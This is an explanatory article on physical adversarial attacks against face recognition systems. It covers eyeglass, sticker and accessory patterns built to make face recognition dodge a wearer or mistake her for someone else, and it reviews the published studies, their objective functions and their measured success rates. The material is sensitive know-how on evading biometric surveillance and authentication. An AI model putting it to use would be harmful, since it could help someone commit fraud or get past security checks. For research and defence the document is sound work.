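# Conspicuousness in physical adversarial attacks on biometric systems

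## Face recognition, adversarial examples and the meaning of conspicuous

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with those stored for known people. People use it to unlock phones, banks to approve payments, border agencies to check travellers and police to search camera footage. A physical adversarial example is a pattern, accessory, makeup or light that someone puts on or near their face so that the software gets their identity wrong. Because the change is physical, people nearby can see it too, and a guard may stop someone wearing garish printed glasses even if the glasses fool the camera.

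The literature on physical adversarial attacks against face recognition is recent and fairly small. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found 40 relevant papers from 2016 to 2024 for *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024).

### From a camera image to a match

A detector first finds the face in the image and marks a few landmarks on it, usually five: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the image until the landmarks sit at fixed positions on a template, and it crops away the rest. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, say that deployed systems work this way, whereas many laboratory tests just shrink the whole photograph. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*,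 report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a face recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors.

Some systems next check that a live person is in front of the camera. This step, called presentation attack detection, anti-spoofing or liveness detection, uses automated checks for masks, photographs and other artefacts. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition* (Pararajasingham, 2026) distinguishes spoofing, where an impostor holds up a photograph or video of an authorised user, from disguise, where accessories, cosmetics or facial hair make a legitimate user look unlike her stored record. A physical adversarial example fits neither description well, because the wearer is alive and shows her own face but has chosen what she wears in order to cause a recognition error. The six-stage pipeline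 that Kilany and Mahfouz set out has no liveness check, so one cannot assume that a system includes it.

The aligned crop then goes into the recognition model, a neural network that outputs an embedding, a list of numbers representing the face. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of the technology, traces how a surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to an embedding of 512 numbers, and finally to a single similarity score. An attacker needs to change only that score, but she has to do so by changing what the camera records.

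The score is usually the cosine similarity between the new embedding and a stored one. This is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares the two faces the same person if the score is above a chosen value, called the match threshold. Some systems compute a distance instead, and then a match is a value below the threshold. There is no universal threshold. *City Sentinel* (2026), a proposed surveillance system, uses 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system, uses 0.72. Both compute their embeddings with ArcFace, a common type of recognition model, but a score of 0.5 would count as a match only in *City Sentinel*.

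Operators set the threshold by balancing two error rates. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines the false match rate as the likelihood of matching images of two different people, and the false non-match rate as the probability of failing to match two images of the same person. Reducing one can sharply increase the other. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, one of the first studies of physical attacks on face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) trained a network to recognise 143 people. The network output a probability for each person, and they applied the threshold to that probability. At a threshold of 0.90, the network accepted 92.01% of genuine users and 0.4% of the wrong people. Eliminating false acceptances cut genuine acceptances to 41.42%, which they judged unusable.

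The comparison takes two forms. In verification, which is one-to-one, the traveller claims to be the person in the passport, and the system compares her with that record alone. Identification is one-to-many, meaning the system searches a gallery of records. NIST (2021), the US standards institute that tests recognition algorithms, also distinguishes a search with a threshold from an investigation, which has no threshold and produces a list of candidates to examine.

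### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means preventing the system from recognising the attacker as herself, and impersonation means making it recognise her as a chosen other person. In the following example, which uses made-up numbers, Ana is the attacker and Boris is the person she wants to pass for. The system holds a record of each and has a match threshold of 0.40.

| Face at the camera | Score with Ana's record | Score with Boris's record | Result |
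|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, unaltered | 0.71 | 0.12 | Matches Ana |
| Ana with pattern 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | Matches nobody |
| Ana with pattern 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | Matches both |
| Ana with pattern 3 | 0.29 | 0.47 | Matches Boris only |

To dodge, Ana has to lower the score with her own record from 0.71 to below 0.40. Pattern 1 does that, and it doesn't matter whom she resembles afterwards as long as no record reaches the threshold. To impersonate Boris, she has to raise the score with his record from 0.12 to above 0.40, and resembling anyone else more doesn't help. Researchers therefore generally expect dodging to be easier. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) write in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* that an untargeted attack has more choices and more room to alter the output.

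With pattern 2, a door that compares visitors only with Boris's record lets Ana in, but a search of the whole gallery returns both names, with hers on top. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that, in attacks that did not use the target models' internals, most of the altered images that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging. A classifier that picks the single likeliest name from a fixed list cannot behave this way, because naming Boris excludes naming Ana, but a system that compares pairs of embeddings can match one face to both people. This is a serious problem for a criminal, since the log of a successful break-in may also contain her own name.

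Pattern 1 also has a weakness. It keeps Ana from triggering the automatic alarm, but her own record still has the highest score, 0.33, so she would be first on the candidate list if an investigator searched without a threshold.

Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. At 0.50, patterns 2 and 3 no longer pass for Boris. At 0.55, pattern 2 becomes a successful dodge. Parlayıcı and colleagues show that the choice of threshold has distorted published results. Since 2021, researchers have copied the same four thresholds from paper to paper, believing that they gave a false match rate of 1%. On images shrunk whole, without alignment, the rate is between 2.3% and 5.4%. Because these thresholds are too low, they make dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. Correcting them more than halved two published impersonation results.

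An attacker can also evade face detection, the first step in the process. If the detector finds no face, the system makes no comparison, and Parlayıcı and colleagues count that as successful dodging.

### Editing the file and changing the face

NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The change is called the perturbation. In the version that researchers studied first, the attacker has the image file and can alter any pixel by any amount. Wang and colleagues write the adversarial example as $x^{adv} = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is a small number added to each pixel value. An optimisation procedure searches for a $\delta$ that changes the result without visibly changing the picture. One explanation that NIST reports is that such perturbations exist because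 models rely partly on features that do not match human perception.

An attacker walking past a camera can't edit the image file. She can change her appearance, but the lens, the lighting, her distance and the angle of her head affect the pixel values that reach the model. Wang and colleagues write this case as $x^{adv} = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot p$, where $M$ is a mask equal to 1 where the sticker or pair of glasses sits and 0 everywhere else, and $p$ is the pattern on it. The image outside the mask stays the same, so the attacker has to do more with the small area she can change.

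A physical attacker also loses precision, because she can't hold her head still to within half a pixel. Parlayıcı and colleagues worked only with image files, without physical interference, and found that shifting the image grid by half a pixel reduced one standard attack's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. A second attack, built from coarser patterns, lost at most 3.5 points.

The real cases that NIST lists as evasion are cruder than adversarial examples in this narrow sense. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including people wearing masks, using deepfakes or showing pictures of others. In a later case, US prosecutors described a man who used wigs while verifying fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud. NIST does not mention a pattern computed against a model in either case.

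### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each change to the image would affect the score. Few real attackers have this knowledge, since companies do not usually publish their models. Researchers still study white-box attacks because they test a system against the strongest adversary it could face.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. She may be able to send the system images, observe the scores or just the final decisions, and improve her perturbation by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is practical against an online service but hardly against a camera in a bank lobby. She can instead use transfer, which means computing the perturbation on her own substitute model and relying on it to work against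 the real one. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. NIST calls an attack grey-box when the attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

An attacker who develops a perturbation on a substitute model has reason to make it larger than the substitute requires, and therefore easier to see. A perturbation that barely succeeds on the substitute may fail on the target, whose decision boundaries are different. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect of perturbation size for one standard digital attack, tested on models that had not been used to create it. The attack evaded recognition 3.2% of the time when no pixel value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255, 59.6% of the time at 16 steps, and 96.3% at 32 steps. These figures come from the unaligned test that the same paper criticises, so they somewhat overstate the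 attack's success, but the rise is steep enough that it would remain after correction.

### Imperceptible and inconspicuous

Research on digital attacks usually aims for imperceptible perturbations, which a person could not see even when closely comparing the altered image with the original. Kilany and Mahfouz use the word "imperceptible" throughout their survey. Imperceptibility is mostly the wrong standard for a pattern on a pair of glasses, because anyone can see the glasses.

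Sharif and colleagues, who printed eyeglass frames that misled recognition models, proposed a standard better suited to the physical world. They call an attack inconspicuous if neither people at the scene nor people watching the camera feed should notice that an attack is under way. The alteration may be imperceptible, or it may be visible but look natural, as ordinary tortoiseshell frames do. A person who wears excessive makeup to evade a bank's surveillance system fails this standard, because even if the software misses her, bystanders will notice her and the police can respond by ordinary means.

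The definition names two observers, someone physically present and someone watching the camera feed, and an attack can go unnoticed by one but not the other. Near-infrared light on a face is invisible to people in the room but may show up as glare on the feed. A poorly printed pattern might look wrong to someone across a counter but go unnoticed on a small, grainy monitor.

They gave two reasons for wanting an attack to be inconspicuous. First, it can withstand at least a cursory investigation, because a guard who glances at the person or the screen finds nothing to follow up. Second, it gives the attacker plausible deniability, since the failure can be passed off as chance or system error. Recognition systems sometimes fail without an attack, and many people wear glasses, so a shopper whom the software missed can say that it made a mistake.

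An accessory can offer one of these protections without the other. Glasses may go unnoticed while worn, but if someone examines them closely, a strange printed texture is hard to explain as chance. The type of error also matters. Sharif and colleagues point out that being misidentified may raise more suspicion than going undetected by the system, for instance at an airport checkpoint where staff compare detected faces with those of expected passengers.

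They also acknowledged that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects, which they had not run, could measure it adequately. They claimed only that their results strongly suggest unnoticed attacks are possible, and they left building and testing an attack that meets this standard to future work.

"Attacker" is a technical term here and implies no bad intent. Sharif and colleagues' example of an attacker who wants deniability is a customer avoiding face recognition by shops. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of privacy methods, covers adversarial glasses, stickers, cosmetics and fabric masks as ways of protecting the wearer. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most privacy tools instead work on image files. Fawkes and LowKey, two early examples, alter a person's photographs before she posts them online. Papers on such methods report protection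 above 90%, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found these figures unreliable. When they passed the same protected images through a realistic pipeline with detection and alignment, one standard attack lost 56% of its measured protection and a more robust one lost 7%.

A protester and a fraudster therefore face the same two questions. When does being visible stop a perturbation from working, given that someone must be looking and must find it odd enough to act on? How much less effective against the recognition model does a pattern become when its maker uses only shapes, colours and places on the face that look ordinary?

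## Why a perturbation that survives the camera is usually visible

Sharif and colleagues tried their attack on image files before printing any glasses. They randomly picked 20 of the 2,622 celebrities that a network recognised and let an optimisation procedure change any pixel on the face. Dodging and impersonation succeeded every time, on three photographs of each person. Face pixels changed by an average of only 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people would probably not see. The researchers had to multiply the changes by 20 to show them in an illustration.

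Sharif and colleagues also printed a perturbation and scanned it. The scanned pixels differed from the intended ones by 22.9 steps on average, more than 13 times the change the attack relied on. They concluded that whole-face attacks were far from practical. A person probably can't alter her skin that precisely, and even if she could, printing and capture errors would likely ruin the attack.

The comparison of 1.7 with 22.9 is less decisive than it looks because a recognition network combines tens of thousands of pixels. An error can be much larger than the perturbation at each pixel and still be smaller in total.

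### Which errors cancel

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. The model multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, for a total increase of $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. With enough pixels, the score can shift a lot even though each change is too small to see.

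Random error isn't aligned with the weights this way. If the error at each pixel is as likely to be positive as negative, and doesn't depend on the error at neighbouring pixels, most of it cancels, and the typical total grows only with the square root of $n$.

Sharif and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all. If every weight has size 1, changing each pixel by 1.7 in the right direction moves the score by about 85,000. The printing error had a standard deviation of 38.22 around its average of 22.9, which gives a root-mean-square error of about 45. With random signs, this error typically moves the score by about 10,000 (45 times the square root of 50,176), so the perturbation would easily survive.

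Printers and cameras also make errors that depend on the pattern, and these don't cancel. Blur from a slightly soft lens, for example, mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so if the attacker makes one pixel lighter and the next one darker, both end up closer to grey. The error at each pixel opposes her change. Similarly, a printer can't produce every colour a screen can, so it replaces very vivid colours in the pattern with duller ones. Both errors weaken the perturbation at pixel after pixel, so using more pixels doesn't help.

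An even tint across the picture may do little harm by comparison, because it pushes pixels with positive and negative weights in the same direction, so their effects on the score partly cancel out.

### Invisible patterns on flat paper

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested how well small perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They altered photographs of objects and animals to fool an image classifier, without adapting the patterns to printing. They printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and measured how many of the successful attacks then failed because the classifier got the right answer again.

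Simple patterns survived printing and photography best in a test by Kurakin and colleagues, who selected pictures whose digital versions the classifier had confidently misread. When a crude one-step method had changed the pixels by 16 intensity levels, printing and photography undid only 5.1% of the attacks, compared with 49.5% at 2 levels. For a more finely tuned method that aimed for a particular wrong label, the process undid 87.5% of the attacks at 16 levels and 93.1% at 2. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the finer method relies on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy.

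They also applied distortions one at a time to the image files. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks from two methods and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid more, as many as 80% to 90% of the finely tuned attacks. The results for brightness and blur fit the linear account, but under that account random noise should have undone fewer attacks. Real networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are unusually non-linear in adversarial directions. A finely tuned perturbation may therefore depend on an exact combination of pixel values that even random noise disturbs.

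Kurakin and colleagues went no higher than 16 steps because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. So some nearly invisible perturbations do survive a camera.

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) got further in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* by including the real printer and camera in the optimisation. At each iteration, they printed the current image, photographed it and used the classifier's response to the photograph to calculate the next change. The classifier recognised five of the six original pictures from their printouts. After the attack, which changed no pixel value by more than 4 levels, it recognised none. It still recognised three when the same attack was computed without the printer and camera.

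This is good evidence that a perturbation needn't be visible to survive the camera, but the conditions were very favourable. The pictures were flat, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the software used markers on the page to locate the crop. Even so, Xu and colleagues thought small cropping errors had weakened the attack. They also hid perturbations of at most 8 steps in patches that disrupted object detection, but that was in a driving simulator, with no printing. To repeat the paper experiment on a face, an attacker would have to wear version after version in front of the target camera while keeping her head in the same position.

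Most attackers have to allow for distortions they can't measure. Xu and colleagues note that the usual ways of doing this all make the perturbation larger.

### The objective behind the glasses

Sharif and colleagues moved the perturbation from the skin to a pair of eyeglass frames, which an attacker can print and put on. For impersonation, they searched for the pattern $r$ that minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r, t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r).$$

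Here $X$ is a set of photographs of the attacker, $t$ is the person she wants to impersonate, and the constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the second and third terms. For dodging, the first term instead rewards a low probability for the attacker's own name.

The classification loss is small when the network gives the target a high probability. It is summed over many photographs that differ slightly in pose and expression, so a pattern that works on only one of them has a high total loss. Sharif and colleagues also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at each step of the search, since glasses move when people wear them. This term does not penalize any appearance, so if garish speckles lower the loss, the search will produce them.

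The second term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

A single flat colour has a total variation of zero, and a field of random speckles has a very high one. Minimising total variation therefore turns speckles into patches whose colours change gradually. Natural images consist largely of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern should be easier to pass off as ordinary. It should also survive the camera better, because cameras don't accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels. This is a rare case where one change helps with both. But a smooth pattern can still look strange, such as broad blotches of pink running into green, which have a low total variation but are uncommon on glasses.

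The third term, the non-printability score, deals with colour. For a pixel of colour $\hat{p}$ it is the product of the distances to every colour in a set $P$ that the printer can produce:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|.$$

If the pixel matches one of the printable colours, one distance is zero and so is the whole product. Minimising the sum of these products over the pattern steers the search away from colours that would come out wrong. This reduces the kind of error that doesn't cancel. The printer also rendered printable colours inaccurately, so Sharif and colleagues measured how requested colours came out and corrected for the difference. The term limits the palette to colours the printer can reproduce, many of which would look odd on glasses.

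None of the three terms measures whether an onlooker would be suspicious. Shen, Yu and colleagues objected in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) that colourful frames look unusual because most real ones are a single solid colour. Sharif and colleagues themselves later learned patterns from pictures of real frames. A term for ordinary appearance would compete with the classification loss, as the smoothness and printing terms already do, because it might rule out patterns that would have fooled the network.

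### Working from every angle

The photographs in $X$ all showed the attacker head-on. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, proposed a more general method called expectation over transformations. The attacker first chooses a range of conditions, such as distances, rotations, lighting levels and colour errors. The procedure then draws random examples from this range, simulates how the object would look in each, and changes the pattern to improve the average result. It repeats this with new examples until the pattern works across the range. In symbols, it looks for the altered object $x'$ that maximises

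$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x')) - \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\big],$$

where $T$ is the range of conditions, $t$ is one condition drawn from it, $y$ is the label that the attacker wants, and $x$ is the unaltered object. The distance $d$ estimates how different the two objects look to a person, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference counts against the pattern.

For the glasses attack, Sharif and colleagues measured one printer's errors and corrected for them. Athalye and colleagues found that colours varied from one 3D print to the next, so they instead looked for a pattern that tolerated random colour errors. They expected that a more accurate printer would allow a smaller perturbation.

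A pattern that has to work in many positions can't rely on fine detail. Suppose a linear model's weights alternate in sign from one pixel to the next, and an attacker's pattern matches them exactly. If the pattern moves sideways by one pixel, every change lands on a weight of the opposite sign and the whole effect reverses. Averaged over the two positions, the effect is zero, however strong the pattern. If the weights instead alternate in blocks eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift puts only one pixel in eight on a weight of the opposite sign, which leaves three quarters of the effect. The attacker can make up the loss by making the pattern a third stronger. The resulting pattern is coarser and stronger, and both changes make it easier to see. This fits the half-pixel test by Parlayıcı and colleagues, where the coarser patterns held up far better.

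Lighting also increases the required strength. If glare halves the contrast between the pattern's colours, the pattern needs about twice the contrast to have the same effect, and it keeps that extra contrast in good light.

Athalye and colleagues state the general rule that a larger range of conditions requires a larger perturbation. For example, tolerating rotations of up to 30 degrees requires a smaller perturbation than tolerating rotation, movement and changes of size together. For 1,000 flat images, their patterns produced the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random simulated views. For 200 patterns on simulated solid objects, which the camera could see from any side, the figure fell to 83.4%, even though the average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times as large. The two tests used different images and different ways of setting $\lambda$, so the factor of 100 doesn't cleanly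 measure how much the extra viewpoints increase the perturbation needed, but the increase is consistent with the rule.

They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each one 100 times while moving around it. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. Some of the study's perturbations were imperceptible and others were noticeable. The method doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the chosen range, so an attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be has a reason to choose a wide range.

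### Small areas need large changes

The frames in the glasses attack covered only about 6.5% of the aligned picture, or roughly 3,260 of its 50,176 pixels. In the linear model, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, so if $n$ falls to 6.5% of its former value, $\epsilon$ must be about 15 times larger (1/0.065) to have the same effect. The average change of 1.7 would then have to rise to about 26.

| Share of the image covered | Pixels | Change needed per pixel |
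|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,176 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 5,018 | 17 |
| 6.5% | 3,261 | 26 |
| 1% | 502 | 170 |
| 0.5% | 251 | 340, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 255 |

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for linear classifiers. Restricting a perturbation to $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$ multiplies the length needed to fool the classifier (the square root of the summed squares of the changes) by the square root of $d/m$. For 6.5%, that factor is about 4. This agrees with the example, where making 15 times the change on one fifteenth of the pixels also multiplies the length by about 4. Random directions spread the extra change over the whole picture, where it may remain hard to see, but a pair of glasses concentrates it on the frames.

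The example rests on several simplifications:

- The network is linear, which real networks are not.
- All the weights are the same size. If the area around the eyes matters more to the network than the rest of the face, the frames need a smaller change than 26.
- The 1.7 applies to the whole image. Sharif and colleagues averaged it over the face alone, and if the face filled 70% of the picture, the result would be 18.
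- The camera records the pattern perfectly. Any allowance for blur, dull colours or movement raises the figure.

The exact number therefore means little, but 26 is well above the 16 steps at which Kurakin and colleagues stopped, and in practice the frames can change by even more. Kurakin and colleagues drew the same contrast, noting that they could change every pixel by a small amount, whereas the glasses attack could change only a few pixels but by a large amount.

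The success of sticker attacks also depends on area. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90.32% when the stickers grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixels. Shen and colleagues report that adding stickers generally makes an attack more successful, until they cover the face like a mask and liveness detection can catch them. An attacker can thus use a strong pattern on a small area or a weaker one on a larger area, but people can see either.

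### What happened when people wore the glasses

When the frames were drawn onto photographs, dodging succeeded in every attempt against three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time against two of them and in 91.67% of attempts against the third, which could recognize 2,622 people. Sharif and colleagues suspected that the rate was lower because, with so many people in the system, other identities lay between some attackers and their targets.

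The physical test used the 143-person network and a smaller one trained to recognise 10 people. The first three authors wore the printed glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 pictures per session. Without the glasses, both networks identified all three correctly in every picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which each attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded 0.85 for the smaller network or 0.90 for the larger.

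| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third author | 10 | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Second author | 10 | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| First author, larger frames | 10 | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| Third author | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second author | 143 | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| First author | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

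Dodging was reliable, but impersonation depended heavily on who was impersonating whom. The third author, a 41-year-old white man, passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in most pictures, while two other pairings worked only about one time in six. Sharif and colleagues suggest that one in six may be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts. The threshold removes that possibility here, because it reduced the success rate of both pairings to zero.

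The first author's results against the smaller network show most directly that a successful attack can require a more visible perturbation. The network recognised him in every picture when his frames covered about 6% of the image. He evaded recognition in 80% of pictures only with frames covering 10%, which Sharif and colleagues acknowledge were less inconspicuous. Their explanation is that he was the only one of the ten people in the training pictures who wore glasses, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with him. The normal frames worked every time against the larger network, so the difficulty came from this combination of person and network. He also needed the larger frames for his impersonation attempt, which still mostly failed.

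These results show that a printed pattern can survive a real camera, but they come from only three people, all of whom designed the attack, and cover six impersonation pairings under one set of indoor conditions. Sharif and colleagues warned that an attacker on a street may not control the lighting or their distance from the camera. The researchers also had full access to the networks they attacked. A successor to these glasses later did much worse than stickers in Shen and colleagues' physical tests on newer models.

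"Accessorize to a Crime" also reports a test on the commercial service Face++, whose internals were unknown, using image files. Four impersonation pairings succeeded in all three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pairing. Dodging took little effort, since randomly coloured glasses immediately fooled the service on several pictures. Some dodging success may therefore come from putting a bright object on the face, and a study that doesn't test random patterns can't show how much its computed pattern adds.

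### Hiding from the face detector

Sharif and colleagues also tried to stop the software from finding a face at all. They attacked the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular one, which runs each part of a picture through a series of tests and rejects it at the first failure. The attacker therefore only has to make her face fail one test.

They worked with image files of 20 faces and allowed changes anywhere on the face. The attack succeeded on 19, with an average change of 16.06 per pixel, which they called relatively high and noticeable. This figure is the sum of the changes in red, green and blue, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.7 for recognition.

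Sharif and colleagues then added accessories to the faces, chosen for their colour and contrast: eyeglasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, a winter hat and eye black, the dark grease athletes wear under their eyes. All 20 faces then escaped detection, and the average further change fell to 3.01. They count this as a gain in plausible deniability, but the 3.01 excludes the accessories, which altered the picture far more than the remaining perturbation did. Whether the attacker is less conspicuous depends on the place and season, because a winter hat draws no attention at a bus stop in January but might in a bank in July.

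## Eyeglasses, hats, stickers and masks designed to look ordinary

An attacker who can't make her pattern invisible can put it on something people already wear. Ordinary glasses and hats draw little attention, but the attacker still has to make the pattern on them look like a normal design. Wang and colleagues list this among the special difficulties of physical attacks, which need a common object to carry the perturbation and should look natural in their surroundings.

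### Teaching a network what glasses look like

The 2016 glasses had an ordinary shape, but nothing in the optimisation favoured ordinary colours. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, first tried to fix this with rules. In one attempt, they started with solid-coloured frames and gradually adjusted the colour until the network failed, while holding one or more colour channels fixed. In another, they used an evolutionary algorithm to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. These approaches had limited success or failed completely. The rules also described glasses poorly, since real frames are often not symmetrical.

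The researchers concluded that they could not define inconspicuousness mathematically and could only specify it through examples. They collected pictures of glasses from the web, kept 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background, and copied the colours and textures onto one fixed frame shape. The method therefore learns only the ordinary colours and textures of glasses.

They called the method adversarial generative nets. It uses three neural networks:

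- The generator turns a short list of random numbers into a picture of frames.
- The discriminator receives both real and generated designs and learns to tell them apart.
- The face recognition network is the one under attack. It doesn't change during training.

The generator and discriminator on their own form a generative adversarial network, a standard technique for producing realistic images. As the discriminator gets better at spotting fakes, the generator has to produce more convincing ones. To turn this into an attack, the software draws the generated frames onto photographs of the attacker, runs the photographs through the recognition network and calculates which changes to the frames would make the attack stronger.

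The generator thus gets two corrections. One, $d_{real}$, would make the frames look more like the real designs, and the other, $d_{fool}$, would make them better at fooling the recognition network. The software scales both to the same length and combines them:

$$d = \kappa \, d_{real} + (1 - \kappa) \, d_{fool}.$$

Learning from examples did not remove the conflict between looking ordinary and fooling the network. With $\kappa$ near 1, the frames look realistic but may not fool the network, and with $\kappa$ near 0 the reverse is true. Sharif and colleagues found the best compromise at $\kappa = 0.25$, which puts a quarter of the weight on realism. They also limited training to a single pass through the data, because longer training made the glasses conspicuous.

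### What the learned glasses achieved

Random patterns can also fool a network, so the team checked how often ordinary glasses from the generator did so before any attack training. To make the recognition networks harder to fool, the team had trained them on pictures with such glasses added. The ordinary glasses still caused dodging in 3% to 22% of cases, depending on the network, and impersonation in about 1% or less. After attack training, dodging succeeded every time in image files and impersonation succeeded in 88% to 100% of attempts.

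For the physical test, three members of the team wore 3D-printed frames with the patterns stuck to the front, under indoor conditions much like those of 2016. Each of them attacked four networks, two trained to recognize 10 people and two trained to recognize 143. Each attack was tested on about 75 video frames. Dodging succeeded in an average of 97% of frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation succeeded in an average of 70%, compared with 31%.

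Averaging the published results for each wearer shows where the improvement came from.

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, learned glasses | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, learned glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Second author | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |
| Third author | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |

Almost all of the gain in dodging came from the first author, who had also needed larger frames in 2016. The old method already worked for the other two wearers. Impersonation improved for all three, which is better evidence that the new method is stronger.

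The impersonation figures still overstate the new method's success. When an attempt failed, the team picked another target at random, so it took 22 targets to get the 12 reported results. The published table compares the two methods on the targets that the new one had managed to impersonate, which favours the new method. In 4 of the 12 cases, no frame reached the confidence threshold that a careful operator would set.

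The learned glasses also worked under changing light. The researchers included a model of how brightness alters the printed colours, then tested the glasses at light levels ranging from a dim corridor's to a bright shop's. The average success rate was 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation. Without the lighting model, the first author's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%.

The new glasses also looked more ordinary. In a rating study, 301 participants took them for real designs more often than they did the 2016 glasses, though less often than genuine designs. A better search can improve both appearance and strength because the older patterns were not the best available at either. Many patterns will fool a given network, and some look more like real glasses than others. The 2016 search stopped at the first one it found, whereas a generator can produce many. The team sampled 48 for each attack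 and kept the most effective.

The team also tried a cruder restraint, allowing the attack to change each pixel of a solid-coloured frame only slightly. This worked badly, with an impersonation rate between 3% and 13% in image files. Keeping every pixel close to a plain colour rules out garish patterns, but it also rules out most real designs, which would have looked normal.

### One design for many wearers

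Sharif and colleagues also looked for glasses that anyone could wear to avoid recognition. When they trained one generator on a large number of people, its patterns became conspicuous and no longer resembled real glasses. A pattern for one wearer has to change the network's output for only one face. Each additional face adds a requirement, so fewer ordinary-looking patterns meet them all. Similarly, a wider range of viewing conditions requires a larger perturbation.

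The software sorted people into groups of ten with similar face embeddings and trained a separate generator for each group. A pattern that works for one person in a group is more likely to work for the others, so the search has more ordinary designs to choose from. Members of the team judged the results less conspicuous than those from a single generator.

Generators trained this way on 100 people produced ten pairs of glasses that let 92% of the remaining people evade one network and 94% evade the other. The test used only image files and counted a person as evading recognition if any of the ten pairs worked, so she would have to know which pair to choose.

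### The objection from newer models

All of these glasses were designed with full access to the target networks, which recognised at most 143 people. Only 20% to 52% of the successful dodging frames still worked when the team tested them on a network of a different design.

Zheng, Fan and colleagues wrote in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) that the eyeglass attacks fail against state-of-the-art models such as ArcFace, citing a check in an earlier paper about stickers on hats. ArcFace models train on millions of pictures of tens of thousands of people, and they compare pairs of embeddings instead of choosing from a short list of names. To dodge recognition, an attacker therefore has to lower her score with her own record below the match threshold, which may require a large drop. Making someone else's name slightly likelier than her own isn't enough.

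The objection is reasonable, but other evidence suggests that "fail" is too strong. Shen and colleagues tested the learned glasses against FaceNet, ArcFace and the similar CosFace. In image files, both the glasses and Shen and colleagues' own stickers had high success rates. The glasses fell behind in physical tests, where the stickers improved the success rate by about 50%. This doesn't fully answer Zheng and colleagues, because Shen and colleagues attached a classifier with about 150 names to each model, so the attacker again faced only a short list of possible identities. Still, newer embeddings alone evidently did not stop the glasses from working in image files.

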